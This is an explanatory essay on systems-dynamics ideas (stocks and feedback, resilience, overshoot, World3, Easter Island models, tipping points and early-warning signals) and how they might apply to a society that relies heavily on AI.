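# How societies that run on AI could drift toward collapse, and what stabilises or restores them

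## Stocks, feedback loops and what counts as collapse

Societal collapse is the rapid loss of much of a society's organisation, including its administration, trade, division of labour and the services people count on. Archaeologists and historians have long studied it in past civilisations. A newer question is whether it could happen to a society that hands a growing share of its work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) and runs its supply chains, power grids and offices with little spare capacity. Could such a society drift into collapse even though nobody intends it and each step looks sensible? If it began to, what would stabilise or restore it?

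The US economy has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a labour-market analysis that Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*. The gap comes more from firms not hiring than from layoffs, and AI is a possible cause. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI saw their initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. An employer who lets software do a beginner's work may be acting reasonably. But experienced workers start as beginners, and no single firm has much reason to consider how many experienced workers the country will need in twenty years.

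### A workforce as a bathtub

A quantity that accumulates, such as water in a tub, money in an account or skilled people in a profession, is a stock. The rates at which it fills and drains are its flows. If S is the stock, I the inflow and O the outflow, then

dS/dt = I − O,

so the stock rises only while more comes in than goes out, whatever the inflow is doing by itself.

In this invented example, a country has 100,000 qualified engineers who keep its power grid running. Each trains for five years and then works for forty. Their ages are evenly spread, so 2,500 retire each year and 2,500 newly qualified engineers replace them. Then employers halve the number of trainees they take on, and fifteen years later they return to the old number. The example is optimistic because it assumes that everyone who starts training finishes and then stays in the profession for forty years.

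| Years since the cut | Start training, per year | Qualify, per year | Retire, per year | Qualified workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 93,750 |
| 15 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 87,500 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 81,250 |
| 45 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 81,250 |
| 60 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100,000 |

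For the first five years the workforce does not shrink, because people who began training before the cut are still qualifying. After ten years it is about 6 per cent smaller, a drop that overtime can hide. Average experience rises from 20 years to about 22 by year 15, because the missing workers are young. When employers restore the old intake, the workforce keeps shrinking for another five years while the last small classes qualify. It then stays at 81,250 for 25 years, because a normal intake only replaces normal retirements. It recovers fully only once the small classes have retired, sixty years after the original cut. Training more than 2,500 people a year would speed up the recovery, provided enough people are left to teach them.

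Reasoning of this kind is hard, even for people who have studied calculus. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of people entering and leaving a department store over thirty minutes. About 95 per cent could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. The store is fullest when the two curves cross, but 29 per cent of the students picked the minute when entries most exceeded exits, as if the stock had to peak when its net inflow did. The error persisted with simpler graphs and more familiar settings. Someone who reads in year 15 that trainee hiring has recovered could easily conclude that the shortage is over, when five years of shrinkage are still to come.

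Flows often depend on the stock they fill, which creates a feedback loop. When engineers grow scarce, their pay rises, more school-leavers apply, and the shortage eases. This is a balancing loop, in which a change sets off effects that reduce it. But experienced engineers also train new ones, so a smaller profession has fewer training places and will shrink further. This is a reinforcing loop, in which a change sets off effects that enlarge it. The table leaves this second loop out. Suppose every 100 qualified engineers can take on 3 trainees a year. A workforce of 100,000 then has room for 3,000 trainees, more than enough to replace the 2,500 engineers who retire. At 81,250 it has room for only about 2,440, which is too few even if every place is filled. The threshold is around 83,300 engineers, and nothing in the figures for the year the workforce fell below it shows that it had been crossed.

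Both kinds of loop can act on the same stock at once. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023) presents the argument over population this way. Thomas Malthus described a balancing loop, in which more people meant less food per person, which brought the population down again. Ester Boserup added a reinforcing loop, in which more people also produce more inventions, and so more food.

Delay, the time between a change and the response to it, determines whether a correction comes soon enough. Higher pay may attract applicants at once, but they can't help run the grid for five years. Late corrections also tend to overshoot. In the 1950s General Electric could not explain why its household appliance plants sometimes worked three or four shifts and a few years later laid off half their staff. The MIT engineer Jay Forrester, in *The beginning of system dynamics*, recalls finding out how the company made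 its hiring and inventory decisions, then working through the consequences week by week in pencil. Managers had blamed the business cycle, but their own decision rules could make employment swing even when incoming orders held constant.

### Stable states, drift and two kinds of sturdiness

A stable state is a condition, good or bad for the people in it, to which a system returns after a small disturbance. *Modeling social resilience* (Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues, 2023) calls most systems metastable, meaning that they recover from small shocks, but shocks above a critical size push them away, possibly to a different stable state. The limit beyond which a system no longer recovers is a threshold, and drift is slow movement toward it through many steps that each look reasonable.

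Lake Michigan's trout fishery shows how a system can drift toward collapse while its output looks healthy. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) recounts that the fishery caught around six million pounds of trout a year between 1898 and 1940. Catches then rose noticeably for four years, but by the 1950s the trout were close to extinct. The trigger seems to have been the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after a canal was built. Lampreys were still very few at the time, but the harvest was probably already at the most the population could sustain. Holling argues that fishing had set up the collapse by reducing the trout's ability to withstand a shock over a long period, without obvious signs of trouble. Catch figures exaggerate how abrupt such declines are, as Holling concedes, and we can't know what would have happened without the lamprey.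 Still, several other fish stocks in the Great Lakes followed the same pattern.

Holling distinguished two properties that are both commonly called "stability". He kept that word for how quickly, and with how little fluctuation, a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. He used "resilience" for how much disturbance a system can absorb and still persist. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. In his example, the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canada's forests, had broken out six times since the early 1700s, destroying much of the mature balsam fir each time and becoming very rare in between. The forest therefore has low stability in Holling's sense. But it is resilient, because the outbreaks keep fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and young trees renew the stand, so the whole community has lasted.

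In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling renamed speed of return "engineering resilience" and the size of shock a system can absorb "ecological resilience". The second matters more for questions about collapse, so the word "resilience" on its own is best kept for that meaning. He also described how people used insecticide in the 1950s and 1960s to smooth out the budworm's swings. The spraying kept trees alive and encouraged more pulp mills, but it left both forest and mills exposed to a worse outbreak than any before. Holling thought tight control can also work, since birds and mammals have flourished while holding their body temperature within a narrow band close to lethal. An automated warehouse may clear a jam in seconds, but that doesn't show how it would cope with a month without its software supplier.

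### What the word collapse covers

The usual definition comes from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), which describes collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". A level is established if the society had been at it, or developing toward it, for more than one or two generations. The Carolingian Empire does not meet this condition, so Tainter classes it as an unsuccessful attempt at empire building. A loss is rapid if it happens within a few decades. Slower or milder losses count as weakness and decline. The signs of collapse include less specialisation, less central control, less trade, less flow of information and a smaller territory under one government. The loss is relative to the society's earlier level, so a village can collapse as well as an empire.

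Tainter's definition does not require deaths, misery or cultural decline. Chinese unity effectively collapsed when invaders sacked the Western Chou capital in 771 BC, but Confucius and China's classical political thought emerged during the centuries of war that followed. Since the concern with AI is largely about services that people depend on, it makes sense to add function to the definition, so that collapse means a rapid and large loss of a society's established level of organisation and function. Tainter makes a similar point when he describes the structure that provides services losing capability or disappearing, in a line that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse* reproduces beside his definition.

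Discussions of AI and collapse often conflate three outcomes that call for different remedies, and only one of them, breakdown of function, is properly called collapse. Around 2100 BC the Third Dynasty of Ur, in southern Mesopotamia, set up a vast bureaucracy to collect taxes and tribute, and encouraged more irrigation and settlement. In Tainter's account, this drive for economic and political power led to a rapid collapse. Over the next thousand years or so, the region lost 40 per cent of its settlements and 77 per cent of its settled area. On the timescale Tainter uses for collapse, only the fall of the state qualifies, and the gradual loss of settlements was its aftermath.

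A society, or part of one, can also settle into a stable but bad state. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) describes this happening in depressed districts of American cities. As buildings age, jobs leave and cheap housing draws in people who need jobs. They keep coming until living standards fall far enough to stop the inflow. Any improvement attracts more people, and standards fall until they are barely tolerable again. This is a balancing loop, the same kind that eases a shortage of engineers, but here it keeps people in poverty.

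Forrester concluded that cheap housing made things worse, and he met fierce resistance. He recalls that a New York city official from Harlem told him there was "certainly not too much housing in Harlem" and accused him of leaving out race, but later came to agree with him. Forrester's conclusion relies heavily on his assumption that people move until districts are about equally attractive, but the general pattern of a trap that undoes improvements does not depend on his account of housing. *Ecological resilience* (2016), from the US Geological Survey, likewise uses a thriving city that shifts into a poverty trap to illustrate a system that has exhausted its resilience. "Collapse" may be a fair word for a fast, deep fall into the trap, but it is a poor word for the decades afterwards, when the trouble is that the situation holds steady.

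A society can also work well while its people lose their influence over it. In an imagined country, AI systems assess taxes, plan the power supply, draft laws and choose whom firms hire. The power supply stays reliable and incomes rise. Citizens vote, but ministers cannot follow the systems' reasoning well enough to change course, and a strike would stop nothing because the work no longer needs the strikers. On Tainter's list of signs, this country may well do better than before, with more specialisation, coordination and flow of information. It has not collapsed, so anyone watching only for collapse would judge it healthy. Spare generators and food reserves help against breakdown but would not restore citizens' influence. Whether their loss of control makes a later breakdown more likely depends on which balancing loops had relied on them.

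### Where the approach comes from, and how far to trust it

Forrester came to social systems from wartime engineering. At MIT he had worked on servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to correct their own errors, for radar antennas and gun mounts. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) treated feedback as a principle common to machines and living things. Forrester moved to MIT's new management school in 1956, and the pencil exercise for General Electric grew into the field of system dynamics. *Fons et origo* (Lane, 2022) calls Forrester's *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) the field's founding work. Models of cities followed, then models of world population and industry. Ecologists reached similar ideas through equations for predators and their prey, which is where Holling's paper starts.

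A model of this kind begins with assumptions about what accumulates, what fills and drains it, and what rules people follow. The computer then works out what these assumptions jointly imply. Forrester says that modellers do not derive such a model statistically from past data, and that it is only as good as the expertise behind it. In his experience, people are usually more right about the parts of a system than about how the whole will behave, and the department-store experiment supports his claim that they misjudge the whole. A model can therefore show that trouble could follow from ordinary rules, without a villain or an outside shock, so a society is not necessarily safe just because all its members act sensibly.

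A model can show that a society could collapse, but showing that it will takes evidence from outside the model. Holling warned against reading even complex population models as exact quantitative accounts and preferred to use them as a guide to understanding. Schweitzer and colleagues go further, considering modern society as a whole too complex for formal modelling; their own framework covers teams and other small organisations. If a model of an entire society gives a date for its collapse, the date is much less trustworthy than the mechanism.

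Forrester held that the main obstacle was seldom a shortage of data. That was reasonable for an appliance maker whose managers could tell him their rules, but it is harder to accept for AI, because its abilities change from year to year and the rules change with them. Suppose that from year ten software reliably does half of the grid engineers' work. The country then needs 50,000 engineers, and the 81,250 left in year 20 are a surplus. If the software does the routine half but fails in a storm, the same 81,250 may be far too few. The equation is the same in both cases, and only testing the software in a storm can show which one applies.

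## Growth that overshoots its limits

A profession shrinks when too few people join it. A stock can also run down when the inflow stays the same but people take out more every year. They overshoot when they take more than the inflow can replace and later have to take less. Overshoot requires growth, a resource that is finite or slow to renew, and a warning that comes late.

### Pumping an aquifer dry

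Suppose an aquifer holds 1,000 units of water and rain adds at most 100 a year. Farms pump 50 units in year 0 and 10 per cent more each year after that. They pass 100 units in year 8, but nobody at the wells notices, because stored water makes up the difference. In year 12 they pump 157 units and the aquifer is still about 85 per cent full. It drops below half in year 16, when the farms pump 230 units, and runs dry in year 19. From then on they have only the 100 units that the rain brings, little more than a third of what they used in year 18.

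Even if the farmers noticed at the halfway mark and stopped expanding at once, the remaining water would last less than three and a half years at 230 units a year. They would have to cut their pumping by more than half in that time.

Removing any one of the three ingredients would have prevented the overshoot. If pumping had levelled off at 90 units, the aquifer would have stayed full. If every new farm had brought its own water, there would have been no limit to pass. And if the farmers had compared their pumping with the rainfall each year, instead of waiting for wells to fail, they could have held pumping at 100 units indefinitely. An early warning helps less with oil or copper ore, which do not renew on any useful timescale. No steady rate of use can last, so the warning only gives people more time to find a substitute.

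Technology can delay reaching a limit or raise the limit itself. If deeper wells double the stored water to 2,000 units, the aquifer runs dry in year 23 instead of year 19, and the farms' water use then drops from 407 units a year to the same 100. If engineers instead double the yearly inflow, the aquifer also runs dry in year 23, but the farms can keep using 200 units a year afterwards. Neither project prevents the overshoot while pumping keeps growing by 10 per cent a year.

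Malthus and Boserup disagreed about how far people can move such a limit. Malthus thought that food production could grow only by steady additions while population multiplied. Boserup expected more from invention. The Maya, for example, built terraces, raised fields and reservoirs as their numbers grew. Roman suggests that both can be right on different timescales, because invention relieves each shortage as it comes, but finite land eventually limits growth. Boserup also recognised that intensive farming gets more from each hectare but less from each hour of work. Tainter later extended this idea of diminishing returns to problem-solving in general. Since the industrial revolution, machines and fertiliser have raised yields per hectare and per hour together, which shows that a limit can move a very long way but not how far the next one will move.

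### World3 and its scenarios

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at MIT, applied this kind of reasoning to the whole world. The Club of Rome, a group of economists and scientists, commissioned the book. Its model, World3, grew out of Forrester's work and runs from 1900 to 2100. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's five linked sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution.

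Two reinforcing loops drive the growth. More people have more children, who have children of their own 15 to 30 years later, and more industrial capital allows more investment in capital. Balancing loops involving farmland, resources and pollution counteract this growth, but several act slowly. For example, persistent pollution takes 20 years to have its effect in the standard settings.

In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth* ("business as usual"), resources run short first. Herrington (2021) explains in *Update to Limits to Growth* that industry then has to put more and more of its capital into extracting what is left, which leaves less for farming, health, education and new investment. Output per person falls, and then population falls too. The original book contained twelve scenarios, but most later debate has concerned four.

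| Scenario | What it assumes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run out |
| Double resources | Twice the non-renewable resources | Collapse through pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Double resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline as technology costs rise, but no collapse |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families, a limit on industrial output, and priority for health and education | Population and welfare level off |

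Doubling the resources works like digging deeper wells, except that a different limit takes effect once the first is relaxed. In the stabilised world, growth stops because people choose to stop it, and they have no more technology than in the scenario above.

### Prices, substitution and invention

Many economists thought World3 left out the main way societies respond to scarcity. Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow pointed out that it had no price mechanism. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less, recycle more or switch to aluminium long before the mines are empty. A model without prices will therefore exaggerate how long societies take to respond. Other critics thought World3 gave too little weight to invention. William Nordhaus complained that the modellers had not estimated its equations from data.

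Herrington replies that the book included scenarios with very optimistic technology, and that output still declined in them. She also notes that Solow expected scarcity to produce public demand for higher taxes on resources. Instead, fossil fuels receive subsidies worth 6.5 per cent of world output, on an estimate that counts unpaid environmental damage. Her answer is good on pollution, which has no market price unless governments create one, but weaker on metals and fuels, whose prices can rise without any tax and about which the economists were partly right. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, later accepted that fossil fuels had turned out more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and came to expect pollution to end growth instead.

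A company that owned all the water in an aquifer and could sell it in any year would have a reason to save some for dry years and charge more now. But if each farmer pays only for the electricity to run a pump, the price of water hardly changes until the wells fail.

### What a good fit can prove

Herrington compared the four scenarios with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. Counting ties, the technology scenario came closest seven times, double resources six times, business as usual four times and the stabilised world three times. Herrington found that the scenarios had often barely diverged by 2020, and that one more year of data could change which came closest. Even the stabilised world, in which people changed their priorities in 2002, was seldom far off. Supporters often cite the close match as evidence that World3 was right, but the data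 cannot settle which scenario the world will follow, because they hardly distinguish the stabilised world from one that carried on as before.

Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model itself, using a computer to search for values of 35 parameters that better fit eight data series, which mostly covered the past 50 years. The best set reduced the overall error by 18 per cent compared with business as usual, but still produced overshoot and collapse, beginning between 2024 and 2030. Resource depletion caused the collapse in the model. Other starting values and weightings gave a similar pattern.

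Some of the improvement looks doubtful. The fit for food became slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled. The search also produced a labour-force participation rate of 102 per cent, which is impossible. With so many adjustable parameters, the model can match the data better without describing the world better. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak, and say that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise the economy in a real collapse.

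For 18 years, the farms' pumping follows a curve of 10 per cent growth exactly, which fits a forecast of endless growth just as well as a forecast of a crash. A good fit before the peak therefore supports a model's account of growth but doesn't settle the dispute about the turning point. The years from 2024 to 2030 will be a better test than the previous fifty years, though other events may make the results hard to interpret. Nebel and colleagues point to recent falls in human welfare and education as possible early signs of the turn, but those falls came around the time of the Covid-19 pandemic.

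### Where AI enters these models

In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) added AI to World3, but only as pollution from building and running data centres. In their run, persistent pollution peaks later and 4 per cent higher than in business as usual, and by 2100 it is 45 per cent higher. A rise was to be expected, since they added a source of pollution. They describe the work as a test of whether the model can include AI, and say that their numbers are illustrative. They did not model AI's effects on labour productivity, industrial output or resource use, which could matter more than its pollution. No published version of World3 seems to include these effects yet.

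Other models cover part of the gap. Climate Interactive's *New in En‑ROADS* (2026) describes a climate simulator that now includes data centres' energy use and the emissions from any economic growth AI brings. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI as a source of growth to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. If AI affects growth as past industrial revolutions did, income per person grows by an average of 4.1 per cent a year before climate damage, compared with 1.8 per cent in the usual baseline. But DICE calculates the best path for a planner who knows what is coming and so never gets a late warning. This makes it a poor tool for testing whether faster growth would lead to overshoot.

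### Easter Island in two equations

World3 has so many parts that it is hard to see which of them causes a result. In *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (1998), the economists James Brander and Scott Taylor used only two stocks, a renewable resource S (forest and soil) and a population L:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − αβLS

dL/dt = L(b − d + φαβS)

In the first equation, the resource regrows at a rate r, slowing as it nears its maximum K, while people harvest some of it. The harvest depends on the number of people, the amount of resource left, how efficiently people work (α) and how much they want the product (β). In the second equation, b − d is the birth rate minus the death rate when there is no harvest. It is negative, so the population would die out without the resource. The harvest per person, αβS, raises the birth rate, and φ sets how strongly.

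Brander and Taylor measured time in decades and set r = 0.04, K = 12,000, b − d = −0.1, α = 0.00001, β = 0.4 and φ = 4, starting with 40 settlers in AD 400. With these values, the population grows when S is above 6,250 and shrinks when it is below. For centuries the resource stays near its maximum and the population multiplies. The population peaks at about 10,000 around 1200, when S has fallen to 6,250. By then people harvest about 4 per cent of the resource each decade, but it regrows by only about 2 per cent. The resource keeps shrinking, and the population falls to fewer than 4,000 by 1722, when Europeans arrived. Eventually the resource recovers and the population grows again. The swings get smaller, and the population settles at about 4,800.

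Births in this model respond immediately to the harvest, but the harvest is a late warning of overuse. It depends on how much forest is left, and there can still be plenty long after people have begun to use it too fast. Slow regrowth also contributes to the swings. Near the resting point, they disappear if the resource regrows at more than about 70 per cent a decade instead of 4.

### Did the collapse happen?

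The model matched the story that Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* made famous, in which the Easter Islanders (the Rapanui) cut down their trees, grew to perhaps 15,000 people, and then fell into famine and war in the 1600s. Marshall (2026) reports in *What really happened on Easter Island?* that newer evidence contradicts this story.

DNA provides the most direct test. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders probably born before the 1860s. A population crash affects which genetic variants occur together in the survivors' descendants. The pattern in these genomes points to a small founding population about 800 years earlier, followed by steady growth. To check this, the team simulated genomes for many possible histories, with and without a second crash in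 the 1600s. Histories in which only 10 to 50 per cent of people survived fitted badly, and the best fit had no second crash. The method estimates relative changes in population rather than absolute numbers, and it rules out a smaller loss less firmly.

Radiocarbon dates support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) finds fairly steady population growth from first settlement until after Europeans arrived. The dates were too few to distinguish between its four explanations, but none of the fitted models included a collapse before European contact. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, do infer population declines from such dates, and link the declines to the effect of a changing climate on food supply.

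Evidence from farming is harder to use. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, searched satellite images for Rapa Nui's rock gardens, where farmers used stones to keep moisture and nutrients in the soil. They found 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, compared with 4.9 to 21.1 in an earlier survey, and estimated that the island could feed about 3,000 people, which agrees with reports by early European visitors. However, their population table uses 760 hectares, while 0.76 square kilometres is only 76 hectares. With the smaller area, the gardens would have fed at most about 390 people, so most food must have come from elsewhere and the gardens would reveal little about population size. Science News' *new study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an ‘ecocide’* also reports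 that other specialists found the data too limited for such conclusions.

The islanders did suffer a catastrophe later. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of them, and smallpox then reduced the population to an estimated 110.

Brander and Taylor's equations may still describe some societies correctly. Brander and Taylor showed that a slow-growing forest could produce a boom and a crash, and chose plausible numbers that reproduced the history of Easter Island accepted at the time. But Moreno-Mayar and colleagues put the first settlement at about 1250, so the population in the model peaks before anyone lived on the island. The forest did disappear, partly because of rats that the settlers had brought. But the assumption that the population would collapse with the forest seems to be wrong, since the islanders also fished and found new ways to farm poor soil. Roman criticises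 the many later versions of the model for adding parameters without trying to improve the match with archaeology.

### HANDY and inequality

HANDY, short for "human and nature dynamics", adds social class to this kind of model. Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published it in 2014. Its four stocks are commoners, elites, nature and stored wealth. Only commoners turn nature into wealth. Both classes live off that wealth, but each member of the elite consumes several times as much as a commoner, up to 100 times as much in some runs.

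Inequality makes overshoot worse by raising the total demand on nature. If one person in a hundred is an elite who consumes 100 times as much as each commoner, the group uses almost twice as much as a hundred commoners would. Inequality also delays a change of course, because commoners go hungry first when wealth runs low, while elites still live well and have little reason to act. In some simulations the commoners die out from hunger, and society doesn't recover even when nature does, because nobody is left to work. In others, people exhaust nature first. A society without elites can also collapse if it uses nature too fast, and an unequal one can last if the consumption gap and the number of elites stay small enough.

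Early news reports called HANDY a NASA study, but NASA said it had not commissioned, directed or reviewed the paper. The scientific objections matter more. Motesharrei and colleagues did not fit the model to any real society, and its assumptions determine much of the result. Elites in HANDY consume but never produce, invent or organise anything, so adding more of them can only do harm. Commoners never rebel, and nobody changes the rate of extraction when nature declines.

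In *Integrating the Social Dimension into World3*, Kessous divided the World3 model's population into three income groups and found that making people richer worldwide brought ecological collapse sooner. Greater equality therefore protects a society from this kind of overshoot only if total consumption stays within the limit. But the delay in HANDY can arise wherever the people who decide how much to use are the last to feel a shortage, even without that model's harsher assumptions.

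## Sudden change under gradual pressure, and whether it gives warning

In Brander and Taylor's model, the islander population overshoots, but it and the forest eventually settle at a single stable state. Other systems have two stable states under the same conditions. They can hold up well while pressure builds slowly, then drop quickly to the lower state and stay there after the pressure eases.

### A pasture with two stable states

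Ecologists often illustrate this with grazing. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, use a model of this kind to compare warning signals. In a simple version,

dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − c·x²/(1 + x²),

where x is the amount of vegetation and c is the grazing pressure, the most that the herd can eat per unit of time. The first term is regrowth, which stops when vegetation fills the pasture at x = 10. The second is what the animals eat. They find little when plants are sparse, eat more as the cover thickens, and level off near c once they are full.

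Vegetation holds steady when regrowth equals grazing. Setting dx/dt to zero, dividing by x and rearranging gives

c = (1 − x/10)(1 + x²)/x,

which is the pressure at which a given amount of vegetation would stay constant. If c always fell as x rose, each pressure would match a single amount of vegetation, and there would be no threshold. But c falls only until x = 1.14, where it is 1.79. It then rises to 2.60 at x = 4.78 before falling again. (The two turning points are the positive solutions of x³ − 5x² + 5 = 0.) At any pressure between 1.79 and 2.60, three amounts of vegetation satisfy the equation. The highest and lowest are stable, and the middle one is a boundary. A pasture just above the boundary grows back to the high state, and one just below it shrinks to the low state.

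| Grazing pressure c | High state | Boundary | Low state | Recovery time in the high state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.89 | none | none | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 3.69 | 0.46 | 5.2 |
| 2.6 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 0.44 | 26 |
| 2.7 | none | none | 0.42 | none |

Recovery time here means the time a small disturbance takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size.

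As a farmer adds animals, the vegetation thins, but at c = 2.6 the pasture still has more than half of what it had at c = 1. Just beyond that, the high state and the boundary meet and disappear, and the vegetation falls from 4.78 to 0.44, a loss of over 90 per cent. The fall reinforces itself because regrowth weakens as plants are lost, while the herd keeps eating almost as much as before.

Selling a few animals will not bring the grass back, because the bare pasture is also stable at c = 2.5. The farmer has to cut the pressure to 1.79, almost a third below the level at which the pasture collapsed, before the vegetation recovers to 7.72. This gap between the collapse and recovery points is called hysteresis, and within it the pasture can be green or bare depending on its history.

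Slow pressure does not always lead to a threshold. If the land could hold only 2 units of vegetation instead of 10, the same equation would have no turning points, and the pasture would thin and recover smoothly. We therefore need evidence to determine whether a school system or a power grid has a threshold.

### Slow pressure, shocks and speed

Slow pressure alone can push a system over a threshold, as when the farmer keeps adding animals. A large shock can do the same at constant pressure, by pushing the vegetation below the boundary. At c = 2, a drought would have to destroy 73 per cent of the plants to do this, but at c = 2.6, destroying 9 per cent is enough. Raising the pressure from 2 to 2.6 removes only a third of the vegetation but most of the pasture's resilience. A run of bad years can have the same effect as one severe drought.

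Whether a system collapses sometimes depends on how fast the pressure changes. Suppose a drought has cut the vegetation to 3 while c = 2. The boundary is at 2, so the pasture is recovering. If the farmer now raises c to 2.5 over twenty units of time, the vegetation has ample time to grow past 3.69, the boundary for the new pressure. If the farmer makes the same change within one unit, the boundary overtakes the vegetation and the pasture collapses. In both cases the pressure ends at 2.5 and never reaches 2.60. This is rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change faster than the system can follow.

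*Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (Panahi, Do and colleagues, 2023) simulated rate-induced tipping in ten real networks of plants and pollinators. Each network was run from 100,000 starting points from which every species would have survived under constant conditions, with the pollinators' rate of decline raised at different speeds. The share of runs that ended in extinction climbed steeply with speed and then levelled off. The paper concludes that slowing the change prevents collapse only if its speed is practically zero, but its own fitted formula suggests that a tenfold slowdown can be enough to make collapse rare. For one Argentine network, the formula gives a collapse in about 30 per cent of cases at a speed of 0.02, but in fewer than 1 in 10,000 at 0.002.

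The pace of AI adoption might matter in a similar way. If a line of work disappears over thirty years, many of its workers can retire or retrain, but if it disappears in three, colleges could face more people than they can retrain. This is only an analogy until someone shows that retraining has such a boundary.

### Why recovery should slow down first

Near the threshold, regrowth and grazing almost cancel out even after a disturbance, so the pasture recovers slowly. As the table shows, recovery takes 1.3 units of time at c = 1 and 26 at c = 2.6. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Most of the slowing happens close to the threshold, because recovery time near this kind of threshold grows roughly as one over the square root of the remaining distance. It less than doubles between c = 1 and c = 2, but increases fivefold between c = 2.5 and c = 2.6.

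When a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, its ordinary fluctuations should become larger and more correlated from one observation to the next. Suppose that a fraction a of any deviation from normal survives until the next observation, and that each step adds a fresh random disturbance with variance σ². The correlation between successive observations, called autocorrelation, is then a, and their variance is σ²/(1 − a²). If recovery slows so that a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance nearly quadruples, although the disturbances are no bigger. An observer could in principle detect both changes in a series of measurements without knowing how the system works, which is why the idea has attracted people who study climate, markets and societies.

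### Yeast, pueblos and simulated pastures

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) reports the cleanest test so far, which used yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar released by its neighbours, and a sparse population grows slowly. Every day the team moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sugar solution and discarded the rest, which worked like a death rate. They located the threshold by starting populations at many densities. When they carried over 1 part in 250, every population survived. Between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,600, survival depended on the starting density, and with greater dilution every population died out.

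They then followed at least 46 copies of the population at each dilution for five days. Closer to the threshold, fluctuations in population size grew more than fourfold relative to the average, and the time over which they stayed correlated rose from under two days to over a week. Variation began to rise at a dilution of about 1 in 1,000, well short of the threshold. A day in salty water wiped out populations at the higher dilutions, while those at lower dilutions recovered. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that other researchers had proposed as a warning, showed no consistent change.

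The size of a population can be a much poorer guide to how close it is to collapse. In *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013), producer yeast broke down sugar and shared the food with a parasitic strain. As conditions worsened, the parasites declined and the producers increased, peaking close to the threshold for collapse.

Researchers can't run repeated experiments on a whole society, so *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) examines a single, unusually detailed history. Farmers in what is now the south-western United States built with timber, and tree rings show the year they felled each tree. Annual counts of felled trees record building activity from about AD 500 to 1300, including several booms that ended abruptly as communities broke up and changed their architecture,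 pottery and settlements.

Scheffer and colleagues divided the record into five periods, removed the slow trend from each, and calculated autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, usually 60 years long. Both rose before four of the five breaks. To test for chance, they generated 1,000 random series for each period with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations. The combined probability of the rises in autocorrelation occurring by chance was 0.0038.

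Poor years for maize occurred throughout the record without ending a period, so drought alone does not explain the breaks. The exception is the last break, in the late 1200s, when the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region during a severe climatic downturn. The warning signs before it were erratic, which would be expected if a shock was the main cause, but the short period and noisy data could also explain this.

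Scheffer and colleagues suggest that discontent spread until people abandoned their old way of life. But tree felling is a very indirect measure of discontent, and several of the breaks were reorganisations in which people moved and built differently. The study is more direct evidence that societies lose resilience before social change than that they lose it before collapse in the strict sense.

*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) presents a newer method that tries to distinguish a real approach to a threshold from a harmless trend. Near a threshold, variance should rise ever more steeply, following a particular family of curves. With each new reading, the method tests whether such a curve fits the variance better than a straight line does. It raises an alarm when the curve fits much better three times in a row.

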